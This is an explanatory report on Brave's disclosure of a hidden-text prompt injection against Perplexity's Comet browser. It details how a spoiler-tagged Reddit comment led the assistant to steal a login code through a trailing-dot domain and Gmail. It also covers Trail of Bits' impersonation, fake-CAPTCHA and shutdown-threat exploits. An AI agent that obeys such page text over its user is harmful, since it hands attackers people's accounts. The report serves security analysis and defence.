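# Brave's 2025 disclosures of hidden-text attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser

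## Comet, Brave's security team and indirect prompt injection

Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. It is agentic, meaning its built-in AI assistant can open pages, click and type for the user as well as answer questions. In July 2025 Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at rival browser maker Brave, found that an attacker could take control of the assistant by placing text on a web page. Brave published the finding in August. In its demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and asked the assistant to summarize it. Instructions hidden in a comment then led the assistant to give away what an attacker needed to sign in to the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that the attack needed nothing further from the user after that request.

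In the demonstration, the attacker obtained the user's email address and a one-time password for signing in to the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity sent the password by email, and Comet's assistant read it in the user's Gmail. The attacker gained no Gmail password and no way to sign in to Gmail. Accounts of the episode often get this wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* described the loss correctly, but Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* described an infiltration of email and linked accounts. A later research paper, *Building Browser Agents* (2025), listed banking portals among the things the assistant had opened, though Chaikin and Sahib mention banks only as an example of what such instructions could target. An attacker could have taken more with the same access, since an assistant that can find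 one message in a mailbox can find others.

### What Comet's assistant can read and do

Perplexity released Comet for Windows and macOS on 9 July 2025. It built the browser on Chromium, the open-source software that underlies Google's Chrome, so Chrome extensions work in it, as SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025) noted at the launch. PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost* reported that access first went to subscribers of the $200-a-month Max plan and some people on a waiting list, while Tom's Hardware names the Pro and Enterprise Pro plans instead. Both describe a restricted and largely paid release. Brave's August disclosure came while Comet still had few users, shortly before Perplexity opened it to everyone for free on 2 October. An Android version followed in November, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Debuts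 AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) reported.

Comet's assistant sits in a sidebar next to the page. At launch, 9to5Mac's *Perplexity launches Comet, its AI-based web browser* listed its uses as summarising pages, answering questions, booking hotels, sending emails and buying products. The same assistant that read pages to summarise them could also act on websites, which is a large part of why a request for a summary could end in a stolen account.

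*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, Trail of Bits' report on a security audit that Perplexity commissioned before the launch, gives the best description of how the assistant works. The assistant can read the current page and the browsing history. Its tools fetch the content of a web address, search the history and operate the browser much as a person would. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, later tested Comet alongside six other products. They found that its assistant saw pages as they appeared to the user, including personal content. It also read what the user had typed into text boxes and typed into them on request, though not into password fields. They ran their tests in January and February 2026, half a year after Brave's, so the July 2025 version may have behaved differently in some respects. But Brave's demonstration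 depended on two of the same abilities, reading a page that only the user should see and typing on another page.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed AI agents, puts Comet in its highest band of autonomy because Comet carries on by itself once the user has set a task. ChatGPT Agent, a comparable product from OpenAI, asks for approval before sensitive operations. The survey's separate entry on the browser, *Comet*, adds that the user can stop the agent at any time and follow its actions in the sidebar, and that the browser is tinted while the agent is active. The entry reports no known case of Comet asking for approval, though this doesn't show that it never does. Windows Central reports that when Guardio, a security company, sent Comet shopping on a fake Walmart page, it sometimes stopped at the final checkout and left the rest to a human. Comet evidently had some safeguards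 in the summer of 2025, but they did not work reliably. A stop button only helps a user who is watching, and few people watch while a browser writes a summary.

Comet runs partly on the user's machine, which holds the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and partly on Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions, according to Trail of Bits. The assistant's tools move data between the two. Perplexity presents this split as a privacy feature. According to TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*, passwords and card details stay on the device, and the servers receive only minimal context when the assistant performs a task. But the plaintiffs in a California class action allege that Comet transmits the full address of every page visited, even when the user has switched off access to the browsing history, according to Engadget's *Perplexity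 hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. That claim is unproven. Keeping passwords on the device does little to prevent the attack that Brave demonstrated, because the assistant needs no password for a site where the user has already signed in.

### The finders and their interest

Chaikin, a Senior Mobile Security Engineer at Brave, did the vulnerability research and wrote it up with Shivan Kaul Sahib, Brave's Vice President of Privacy and Security. Brave was preparing to let Leo, the AI assistant in its own browser, browse and complete transactions for users. It examined existing products for comparison, including Comet and Nanobrowser, an open-source browser extension, and had not set out to audit Perplexity. Brave was a competitor developing a similar product, and its post announcing the flaw also advertised its plans for a safer one.

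This interest may have influenced which product Brave examined most closely (the post gives no results for Nanobrowser) and which defences it recommended. By Sahib's own assessment in a later summary, *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, the work shaped the 2025 debate and OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser.

Brave competes with Perplexity, but an earlier audit by Trail of Bits supports its core finding. In April 2025, three months before Comet launched, Trail of Bits built several exploits against the browser's assistant. Each sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server after the user asked for a summary of a prepared page. Perplexity paid for the audit, and its security lead, Kyle Polley, credits the auditors with helping it find and fix these flaws before release. Brave's attack in July followed much the same route, from a request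 for a summary to the user's mailbox, which suggests that Perplexity had fixed the specific flaws but not the general weakness.

### Why a model can take a page for an order

The weakness, called indirect prompt injection, is older than Comet. A prompt is the text that a language model receives and responds to. In an ordinary prompt injection, the user types something that overrides the developer's instructions to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes the indirect form, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system obeys the content's author instead of its user. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to summarise ten rental applications, and one applicant has added a line in white text on a white background telling any AI system to rank that application first. The injection has worked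 if the summary now favours that applicant, even though the landlord has done nothing careless and can see nothing odd on the page.

Indirect prompt injection can work because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the page as a single sequence of text, with no separate channel for commands. The model produces its answer by continuing that sequence. Firefox makes this unusually easy to see because it displays the prompt that its "Summarize page" button generates. In the example that Roesner and Kohlbrenner reproduce, one message contains the page's title, then its text, then the request to summarise it. Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. A well-written web form that asks for a surname, for example, will store whatever the visitor types as a surname, even if the visitor types a command, because commands reach the program by a different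 channel.

Developers can put labels around the page text and train the model to distrust the text between them. This helps, but the labels are also text, so an attacker can forge them. Trail of Bits found that Comet's assistant would often act on passages disguised as system instructions or messages from the user. The model's resistance is also a learned tendency, which makes it inconsistent. One of the auditors' fake warnings worked only because it contained accidental spelling mistakes; when they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting such attacks, says a model "cannot always tell" which instructions come from untrusted content. It often can, but an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work.

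Greshake and colleagues had already studied a close precedent for Comet, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read and summarise the page a user had open. They found that text invisible to the user could affect the model. They also anticipated attacks on personal assistants that could read and send email. By 2025 a sidebar assistant like Comet's could open the user's other websites and act there, so the same attack could do far more.

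### Sessions, origins and login codes

Browsers have decades of protection against hostile pages, but it did not help against the hidden-text attacks on Comet. The reason lies in what that protection covers and whom it guards against.

When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each later request. While the cookie is valid, the site treats the browser as a user who has already signed in. This state is called a logged-in session, which is why most people can open their email without typing a password. The cookie does not identify who is operating the browser, so a mail service that receives a valid cookie will show the inbox to either a human or an AI assistant.

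Sessions would be dangerous if any page could use them. The main rule that prevents this is the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995. It stops scripts on one website from reading another website's data, so a malicious site open in one tab cannot read the balance from a bank open in the next. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of a page's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. The browser grants a script access only if all three match those of the data. Two pages in the same folder of a site pass this test, but the http and https versions of a page do not, nor does the same site with and without the "www". A host name with an extra full stop at the end also counts as a different host, which Brave's attack exploited.

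The same-origin policy on its own would prevent a travel page's script from reading a forecast it fetches from a separate weather service. Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets the weather service allow this by adding a line to its reply that names the origins that may read it. The browser then lets the script read the forecast. The site that holds the data decides who may read it, so scripts on Reddit's pages cannot read data from a mail provider that has not given Reddit permission.

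Both rules restrict scripts but not users. Wang and colleagues point out that a person who copies text from one site and pastes it into another does not violate the same-origin policy, because the person knows about the transfer and has chosen it. An agentic browser fits badly into this scheme because its assistant is software but opens pages and types into them as a user does. Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy and CORS "effectively useless" against their attack. That describes the outcome fairly, although neither mechanism malfunctioned. No script on Reddit requested Gmail's data. The assistant opened Gmail as an ordinary page in the user's session and later posted to Reddit what it had read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude more generally that where an assistant has this kind of reach, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt injection.

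The last thing the attack requires is an emailed login code. Many services let people sign in without a password by entering an email address and then a short code sent to it. Anyone who enters the code gets into the account, so the method is secure only if the mailbox's owner alone can read what arrives there. An assistant with access to the mailbox breaks that condition when it follows someone else's instructions. The problem extends beyond Perplexity's codes and Comet. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers showed another company's browser agent getting past multi-factor authentication by waiting for the emailed passcode.

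## How text hidden in a Reddit comment became an instruction

The Reddit comment in Brave's demonstration contained only plain English and did not rely on a bug in Reddit or Chromium. According to Chaikin and Sahib, when the user clicked the button to summarise the current page, Comet sent part of the page and the user's request to the language model behind its assistant. The model then began to carry out the steps in the comment instead of summarising the discussion.

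Tangermann's *Using an AI Browser Lets Hackers Drain Your Bank Account* quotes the opening of the comment from Brave's video. The attacker addressed Comet's assistant by name and told it to follow only a list of steps whenever someone asked about the page. Most people would have found this suspicious at once, but the model would receive it along with a request for a summary, which met the attacker's condition because it is a question about the page.

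### What the reader saw and what the assistant received

The attacker put the instructions behind a spoiler tag, which any Reddit commenter can use to cover text, such as a film's ending, with a solid block. Tangermann calls the text "whited-out", but Chaikin and Sahib, who built the demonstration, describe a spoiler tag. Accounts that call the instructions invisible are slightly inaccurate, because a curious reader or a Reddit moderator could have uncovered them by clicking on the block.

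Chaikin and Sahib also list some methods for attackers who run their own website. One is white text on a white background, which readers can't see, although selecting it with a mouse will usually show that something is there. Another is the HTML comment, a note that web developers leave in a page's source code (unrelated to the comments people post under an article). The browser never displays it, so a reader would have to open the source code to find it. Neither method works on Reddit, which doesn't let commenters choose text colours or insert their own HTML. The spoiler tag, which every account can use, achieved much the same effect there.

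Attackers and website owners also hide instructions in other ways. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes live pages with text shrunk to a single pixel or faded until it is almost transparent, and others with instructions in the page's metadata. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-facing servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in material that a browser receives but doesn't display, such as HTML comments, metadata and the headers a server sends with a page.

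These methods work because a person and an assistant can receive different versions of the same page. The browser downloads source code, which contains the words along with directions for displaying them, and draws a picture from it. The person sees the picture. An assistant that works from the source code, or from text extracted from it, gets the words and may lose the directions. White letters on white then become ordinary letters, and the words under a spoiler block become an ordinary paragraph. (An assistant that works from a screenshot has different weaknesses, which Brave examined in its October follow-up.)

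Hiding the text probably mattered less to the attack than the word "hidden" suggests. It only kept the user from noticing the instruction and did not make the model more likely to follow it. Someone who asks for a summary of a long thread usually hasn't read it, so they might also have missed a fully visible comment halfway down.

### Why a comment was enough

An attacker who builds a malicious website still has to get people to visit it. A Reddit comment reaches people who are already there for the discussion, and posting one takes only a free account. The usual advice to avoid unfamiliar websites offers little protection, because these readers have no particular reason to avoid Reddit. This use of a familiar site was Brave's main addition to the April 2025 findings of Trail of Bits, whose auditors had used pages they controlled. The comment also gave the attacker somewhere to collect the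 stolen data, because Comet's assistant could post it in a reply.

Websites have long removed or disabled code in comments before displaying them, because otherwise someone could post a script that would run in every reader's browser. Such a filter would have let Brave's comment through, because its instructions were in plain English. To catch it, a filter would have to judge what the text meant, which is difficult because many legitimate comments also give instructions, such as how to repair a bicycle or reset a router.

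Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and sorted them by who had planted them. Site operators accounted for 80.6%, and contributors of material such as job postings for 17.6%. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, came from user interactions such as forum and blog comments, but these were spread over 81 of the 285 affected hosts (28%). Their share of the total is low largely because some operators repeat the same text across thousands of their own pages.

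Even the count by host is a poor guide to Reddit or Facebook. Google, which ran a similar search, notes that Common Crawl skips websites that require a login or disallow crawling. It also says that prompt injections have appeared on social media, but leaves them for a separate study.

### From the page to the prompt

Comet's source code is not public, so outsiders have had to infer from its behaviour how a page reaches the model. The most detailed attempt is Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, an undated reverse-engineering of the browser. The model sends requests from Perplexity's servers to the browser, where the sidebar passes them to an extension that operates the page. One request converts the page's HTML into Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and links with punctuation. Another returns the accessibility tree, an outline of the page's text and controls that browsers produce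 mainly for screen readers. Both are much shorter than the page's full HTML, which would be too long and cluttered for the model to process.

The choice of format affects which hiding methods work. White text normally survives conversion to Markdown because the converter keeps the words and ignores their colour, but many converters discard HTML comments. *BrowseSafe++* put injections into web pages and checked that each one was still present in HTML, Markdown, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. It lost nearly 15,000 of about 55,000 candidates at that stage, even after moving failing injections elsewhere on the page, though some were rejected because the clean copy of the page did not look clean. Some methods on Brave's list may therefore not have worked against Comet. Chaikin and Sahib name white text and HTML comments as possible attack methods, but their Reddit demonstration covers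 only the spoiler tag.

After Comet extracts the page text, it has to combine that text with the user's request. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) says that a browsing agent's prompt typically contains a description of the agent's role, the current state of the page, the actions available to the agent and a record of earlier steps. The paper bases this largely on Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, and warns that nobody outside the companies can describe the exact design of closed products. The table below applies this general pattern to Brave's demonstration. It is a simplified illustration, not Comet's actual prompt.

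| Position | Text in the prompt | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for the assistant and a list of browser actions it can request | Perplexity |
| 2 | A request to summarise the current page | The user |
| 3 | The title and text of the Reddit post | The person who posted it |
| 4 | Several ordinary comments | Other Reddit users |
| 5 | A comment with steps for the assistant to follow | The attacker |
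| 6 | More ordinary comments | Other Reddit users |

The model receives the text in the middle column, perhaps with labels that mark where the page begins and ends. It does not reliably receive anything like the right-hand column, so it has to infer that information. Labels around the whole page would not separate the attacker's comment from the others, because all of them are page content. The order can also vary, and Firefox, for instance, puts the request after the page text.

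Brave's demonstration shows that the text under the spoiler tag reached the model in readable form, and that the model acted on it when asked for a summary. Chaikin and Sahib also write that Comet passed the page text on "without distinguishing between the user's instructions and untrusted content", but they do not publish the prompt or explain how they know this. If they mean that Comet used no labels to separate the two, the demonstration cannot prove it, because a model may also obey labeled text. It does show that any labels Comet used in July 2025 failed to stop this attack.

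Chaikin and Sahib say that Comet sent only "a part" of the page to the model but not which part, so it is unclear whether a comment far down a long thread would have reached it. They also don't say how many wordings they tried, how often the successful one worked, or which language model the assistant used. Zenity Labs' account doesn't fill these gaps, as it may describe a later version of Comet and deals mostly with the part of the system that runs on the user's computer. Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, says that summary features in general take in everything on a page, including hidden elements and metadata, which is hard to reconcile with Brave's statement that Comet sent only a part.

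### What Trail of Bits found before the launch

In an April 2025 audit, Trail of Bits identified four techniques for getting Comet's assistant to follow a page's instructions. It used them to build five working exploits, all of which stole the user's Gmail messages when the user asked for a summary. Trail of Bits published the results in February 2026, half a year after Brave's post, so the two teams appear to have found the weakness independently.

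Two of the techniques took advantage of the task. When a user asked for a summary, the assistant would often follow "summarization instructions" on the page, as if the page's author were entitled to decide how to summarize it. It was also more likely to comply when a page presented a step as a security measure, such as a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to tell people from programs. The other two imitated someone with authority, either the developer or the user.

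| Exploit | What the page pretended | How the assistant reached Gmail |
|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA | The assistant had to pass an anti-abuse check | The address of the check redirected to Gmail |
| Fragments | The page came in pieces that needed reassembling before a summary | The address of one piece redirected to Gmail |
| Fragments with a threat | The same, with a warning that the assistant might be shut down for poor performance | The same redirect |
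| Security validator | A new policy required a safety check before any summary | The address of a notice redirected to Gmail |
| User impersonation | The user had picked the wrong page and wanted a different one summarised | Instructions on the second page led there |

Four of the exploits relied on a redirect, in which a web address automatically forwards the browser to another one. The assistant was instructed to open what looked like another page on the same website, but the link led to the user's inbox, so a model that would have refused a stranger's request to open Gmail never received one. The assistant then treated the emails as the missing piece of the page, or as the text to be checked, and submitted them to the attacker. In the validator exploit, the attacker's server replied that the content was safe and gave a confidence score. Brave's comment was more direct and named Gmail as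 the site to open.

The user impersonation exploit worked in two stages. The fake message on the first page gave the assistant permission to share personal information with the attacker's website, and the instructions on the second page used that permission. Intruders in conventional hacking also commonly obtain a higher level of access and then use it, but here the attacker needed only a sentence on a web page to obtain that access.

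Trail of Bits reports no success rates, saying only that the assistant "often" followed such text or was "more likely" to, so the audit shows that the techniques worked but not how reliably. Others used these techniques too. BrowseSafe++ added fake policy updates and fake verification requests to its list of attack types because its researchers frequently found them on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

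### Why the wording mattered

The auditors' results suggest that Comet's assistant tried to judge where a passage came from and whether to act on it, and that an attacker could influence that judgement through the wording. Chaikin and Sahib say the model complied because it could not tell page content from instructions and so treated everything as a request from the user. That explanation is too simple, because an assistant that obeyed every instruction on every page would be useless on ordinary pages that contain instructions, such as recipes.

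*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation of how text on a web page can become an instruction. Developers label each part of a prompt by its source, such as the user's message or the output of a tool that fetched a web page. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which source it was attributing a passage to. They then took messages written by real users and labelled them as tool output. In four openly available models, the classifiers still assigned the text to the user with an average probability of 76% to 88%, so the models were identifying the source largely by how the text sounded.

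In a further test, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page to summarise, with a command on it to upload a private file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which claimed that the user had written the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when its internal activity least resembled its response to a user's message, and 70% of the time when the resemblance was strongest. This matches the auditors' success with fake user messages. However, Ye and colleagues did not test Comet, and their classifiers covered models of moderate size, so the result is only a plausible explanation of Brave's demonstration.

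The format in which a model receives a page also seems to matter. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models when the page arrived as plain text, but fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Structure probably helps because it marks which text comes from a metadata field or a comment box. In July 2025, either Comet sent its model too little of this structure or the model made too little use of it.

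These rates are low partly because most injections on the open web are crude, and few are written for a particular product. Brave wrote its comment for Comet. Cohen had a language model rewrite each attack after it failed and reports a 73% success rate against page summaries, although every product he tested had blocked the simple, ready-made versions. His paper is a single-author preprint that describes its results as preliminary, and he counted an attack as successful if the assistant clicked a planted link, which is much less serious than reading someone's email. Still, as one would expect, persistent attacks succeed far more often than the average injection.

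The fake warning that threatened the assistant with shutdown is consistent with this. It worked with three misspelled words but stopped working once Trail of Bits corrected them. A plainer exploit with the same reassembly instructions and no warning had also worked, so adding a correctly spelled threat made the attack less effective. Trail of Bits doesn't explain why or say how many times it repeated the comparison, and language models vary from one run to the next. One possible reason comes from Ye and colleagues, who argue that models resist injections mainly by recognising patterns from their training. A well-written fake warning may have looked like a known trick, and the misspellings may have been enough to disguise it.

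A model that can recognize an injection may still follow it. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, some models correctly identified an injection when the researchers asked them to look for one, but followed the same injection while working on a user's task.

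## From one click on Summarize to a stolen Perplexity account

According to Chaikin and Sahib, the comment led Comet's assistant to read the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, ask Perplexity to send a login code, find the code in the user's Gmail, and post the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then use both to sign in. A person could do each step by hand in a minute or two, and none involves guessing a password or breaking into a server.

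The table below lists the steps of the attack in order. Brave did not test the conditions in the last column, which are inferences from how each step works.

| Step | What it needed | Logged-in session used | What it obtained | What would have made it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant opens Perplexity's account page | The ability to leave the Reddit thread and read another site | Perplexity | The user's email address | A user signed out of Perplexity, or a page that masks part of the address |
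| 2. The assistant opens Perplexity's address with a trailing dot and requests a login code | The email address and a login form | None | An email from Perplexity with the code, sent to the user | A redirect from the dotted address to the normal one, or a CAPTCHA on the form |
| 3. The assistant opens Gmail and reads the code | A mailbox that receives the user's Perplexity emails | Gmail | The login code | A user signed out of Gmail, or one who registered with Perplexity under an address elsewhere |
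| 4. The assistant replies to the Reddit comment | An account that can post in the thread | Reddit (inferred) | A public reply that the attacker can read | A user signed out of Reddit, or a locked thread |
| 5. The attacker enters the address and the code | A code that still works | None of the user's | A new session in the user's Perplexity account | An expired or used code, or one that works only in the browser that requested it |

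The attacker can't know who will open the thread in Comet, so the assistant has to find the user's email address before it can request a code. This lets the attack work on anyone who asks for a summary. An attacker who already had a target's address could request the code from their own computer, and the assistant would only have to read it in Gmail and pass it on.

Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, called the second step an account recovery flow in his summary of Brave's post, but Chaikin and Sahib describe an ordinary login. The difference is small in practice, since Perplexity emails something that lets the recipient in either way. With an ordinary login, though, the attacker did not have to reset anything or lock the user out.

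The assistant also had to carry the address and the code from one website to another. Wang and colleagues explain that agentic browsers keep an interaction history, a record of the user's instructions, what the agent observed at each step and how it responded. The model uses this record as context to decide what to do next. After reading the address on the account page, the assistant could type it into a login form and later into a comment box. Comet needed no unusual feature for this, because an assistant has to remember earlier pages even for ordinary tasks such as comparing two hotels.

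Reddit normally notifies people of replies to their comments, so the attacker would learn of the result. The reply also made the user's email address and a working login code public, under the user's Reddit name. Anyone else reading the thread could have used the code first. The address would have stayed there after the code expired, until somebody deleted the reply.

### The dot at the end of Perplexity's address

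The assistant opened a page at `www.perplexity.ai` for the first step and at `www.perplexity.ai.`, with a full stop at the end, for the second. Both names lead to Perplexity's servers, but the browser treats them as different websites.

The dot comes from the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses of servers. *Domain Concepts and Facilities* (Mockapetris, 1987) describes the names as a tree. Each branching point has a label, and people write the labels from the most specific to the most general, with dots in between. The root, at the top of the tree, has an empty label, so a complete name ends with a dot. The full spelling of `www.perplexity.ai` is therefore `www.perplexity.ai.`, though people normally leave off the final dot.

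Mockapetris used the final dot to distinguish complete names from partial ones, which local software may finish by adding a suffix. An office network might turn "printer" into the full name of a machine in the same building but leave "printer." alone. The distinction rarely matters for a public website. Daniel Stenberg, who wrote the data-transfer tool curl, explains in *A tale of a trailing dot* (2022) that a name resolves to the same set of server addresses with or without the dot.

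Browsers are stricter when they decide whether two addresses belong to the same website. WHATWG, which maintains the URL Standard for browsers, defines two hosts as equal only if they match exactly, and gives `example.com` and `example.com.` as an example of domains that are not equivalent. An origin includes the host name, so the two spellings of Perplexity's address are different origins. Van Kesteren (2022), an editor of the standard, confirmed this in a discussion of trailing dots.

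That discussion concerned sites, a looser grouping than origins. For example, `mail.example.com` and `www.example.com` are separate origins but belong to the same site. Van Kesteren had noticed that the rules for the list used to define sites ignore trailing dots, which might have put the dotted and undotted names in the same site. He thought this was wrong. The current standard keeps the dot, so the dotted name is a separate site. A shared browser test, available on Searchfox, requires browsers to label a request "cross-site" when the only difference is a trailing dot.

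The page can load without any certificate warning that might have made the assistant pause. A website's certificate proves to the browser that it has reached the right server, and Perplexity's would normally carry the name without the dot. But Stenberg (2016) pointed out to the engineers who maintain the web's protocols that, under the specifications, a browser should leave out the dot when it sets up the encrypted connection and include it in the request that follows. WHATWG also notes that the comparison with the certificate ignores the dot.

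The server does receive the dot as part of the request. According to Stenberg's 2022 article, many servers treat the names with and without the dot as the same, while some redirect visitors to the ordinary name and others return an error. A redirect or an error from Perplexity's server would have broken Brave's chain at the second step, but in July 2025 the server evidently returned a working login page.

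### Why the user's login did not carry over

The user was already signed in at the ordinary address, and sites generally show signed-in users their account instead of a login form. The attacker needed the form because filling it in makes Perplexity send a code. Chaikin and Sahib write that the dot creates a different domain "to bypass existing authentication". In other words, the browser did not send Perplexity's login cookie to the dotted address, so Perplexity treated the user as an unknown visitor.

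It is less clear whether the cookie standard requires this. *HTTP cookie processing wrt "public suffixes"*, a post to the mailing list of the group that wrote the standard, summarises the basic rule that a browser returns a cookie only to the host that set it or, if the site asks, to that host and its subdomains. The standard's test for a match, which the post also quotes, accepts two names if they are identical or if the requested name ends in a dot followed by the cookie's domain.

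If a browser applies this test literally, it doesn't send the cookie to the dotted address, because `www.perplexity.ai.` is not identical to `www.perplexity.ai` and its final dot means it doesn't end in `perplexity.ai`. However, software is supposed to convert names to a standard form before comparing them. In a 2022 article, Stenberg interprets the standard as dropping the dot during that conversion, so that a cookie set for one spelling is valid for the other. If browsers worked that way, the user would have been logged in at both addresses and the trick would have been useless.

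Brave's result suggests that browsers keep the trailing dot when they match cookies, whatever the standard was meant to require. In *A Tale of a Trailing Dot (2022)* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of Stenberg's article, one commenter reports the same behaviour from ordinary browsing. Adding a dot to Hacker News's address made the login cookie disappear, and removing the dot brought it back. An anonymous comment would be weak evidence by itself, but this one agrees with Brave's demonstration, and anyone can repeat the check in a few seconds.

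Trailing dots are easy to mishandle. Stenberg made his own software, curl, remove them in 2014 and keep them again in 2022, which introduced two security flaws. In *Trailing dots are the worst*, he describes more fixes from June 2026, including one for a flaw that let a server set a cookie for every site under `co.uk.`. In *Cookies*, a draft replacement for the cookie standard, Van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026) concede that cookies have "many historical infelicities". The attack on Comet relied on the browser treating two host names as different, which follows the URL Standard, and did not need a flaw of this kind.

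The dot let the assistant use Perplexity both logged in and logged out in the same browser. It could read the user's email address on the ordinary site, then request a login code at the dotted address. Signing the user out would probably have produced the same login form, but the user might have noticed. Redirecting the dotted address to the ordinary one would have been only a modest obstacle, because the assistant could presumably have clicked "sign out" instead. The attacker would only have had to change one line of the comment.

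### What had to be true of the user

Chaikin and Sahib mention only that the user had to be logged in to Gmail, but their description implies that the attack also required a Perplexity login. The account page would not have shown an email address to a signed-out visitor, and the dot would have had no existing login to bypass. Most Comet users would have been logged in to Perplexity. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested agentic browsers in early 2026, all of them, including Comet, required the user to sign in to an account with the company behind the assistant.

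The final reply suggests that the user was signed in to Reddit, since commenting requires an account. Otherwise, the assistant would have had to create one, which Brave doesn't mention. If the user had been signed out, the assistant might have collected the address and the code but been unable to post them. An attacker could have avoided this by having the assistant send the data to a server instead, as Trail of Bits did in its exploits before Comet's launch.

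The attack also required the user's Perplexity account to use an email address whose mail arrived in the open Gmail account. This is another inference, but a fairly safe one, since the assistant found the code there. The comment would not have worked on someone who had signed up with a work address at another provider. The attacker could have named other mail services, but the instructions would have been longer and more conspicuous.

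Chaikin and Sahib don't say how long a login code stays valid, and Perplexity does not appear to have published a limit. Such codes commonly expire within minutes, while a comment may wait for days before a Comet user asks for a summary. An attacker who checked the thread only once a day would therefore find mostly expired codes, and would need a simple script to watch the thread and use each code as soon as it appeared.

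It is also unclear whether anyone tested the code on a second device. Some services tie a login code to the browser that requested it, and an attacker could not have used such a code elsewhere. Chaikin and Sahib write that the attacker "can take over" the account with the code and the address, which implies that Perplexity's codes worked in any browser. But when they describe the video, they stop at that possibility and do not mention a completed sign-in. The fifth step therefore rests on their word, though they had every opportunity to check it, and Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability when they reported it.

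### Why browser isolation did not apply

The same-origin policy did not stop the attack because the assistant, unlike a page's script, opened and read each page as the user would. The reply on Reddit also complied with the policy, because the assistant filled in Reddit's own form and Reddit's page sent the text to Reddit's server.

Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) was even less relevant, since no script tried to read another site's data. Even the strictest CORS settings on Gmail would not have changed the result. The assistant carried the email address and the code between sites in its interaction history, where neither rule applies.

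Brave's second disclosure, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), explains the problem more precisely. It attributes the problem to the assistant's use of the user's "authenticated privileges", and so to what the browser let the assistant do. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* similarly says the attack exploited "agent-controlled browsing".

Trail of Bits reached the same diagnosis in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), which describes working exploits against several agentic browsers, including data theft and session confusion. It does not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. Trail of Bits argues that companies have added assistants to browsers and given them the browser's own access to data and credentials. An attacker who controls such an assistant can reach whatever the user's browser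 can reach.

Both rules still kept hostile scripts away from the user's Gmail and Perplexity accounts during the attack. In the University of Washington's account of her research, Roesner recalls that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a person to attack, whereas today people can safely visit almost any site. Comet users are still protected from hostile scripts, but they lose some of that safety when the assistant reads a page and follows an attacker's instructions.

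The remaining protection probably explains why the attacker went after a login code. Stealing the login cookie would have been simpler, but the assistant worked mainly with the contents of web pages, and websites don't print login cookies on their pages. The attacker needed something that a website would display as readable text and that was enough to sign in from elsewhere. An emailed login code meets both requirements, and few other things in an ordinary person's browser do.

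### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers to find out how common this kind of reach is. They assumed that prompt injection sometimes succeeds and asked what each product would then allow an attacker to do. They presented their paper at a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026.

Anyone with two domain names could repeat their method. They built test pages that each named different animals liked by an invented person called Alice. One page said that she liked cats and contained an embedded frame from the other domain that said she liked horses. The researchers then asked the assistant which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the assistant had read across origins. Other pages tested in the same way whether the assistant read hidden text, text further down the page and text that depended on a cookie.

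The researchers counted a behaviour as present if an assistant showed it even once. When an assistant failed or refused, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats. This is a sensible way to test software that behaves inconsistently, but it doesn't measure success rates or establish why an assistant refused. An assistant that won't fill in a form may lack the ability, or its model may have learned to decline. A better attack can sometimes overcome a learned refusal.

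The table shows the results most relevant to Comet. The counts are out of eight because the researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its Agent Mode. The counts include products that first asked the user for permission.

| Test | Comet's assistant | Configurations that did it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a frame from another site embedded in the page | Yes | 4 |
| Read another open tab from the same site | Yes | 6 |
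| Read another open tab from a different site | No | 5 |
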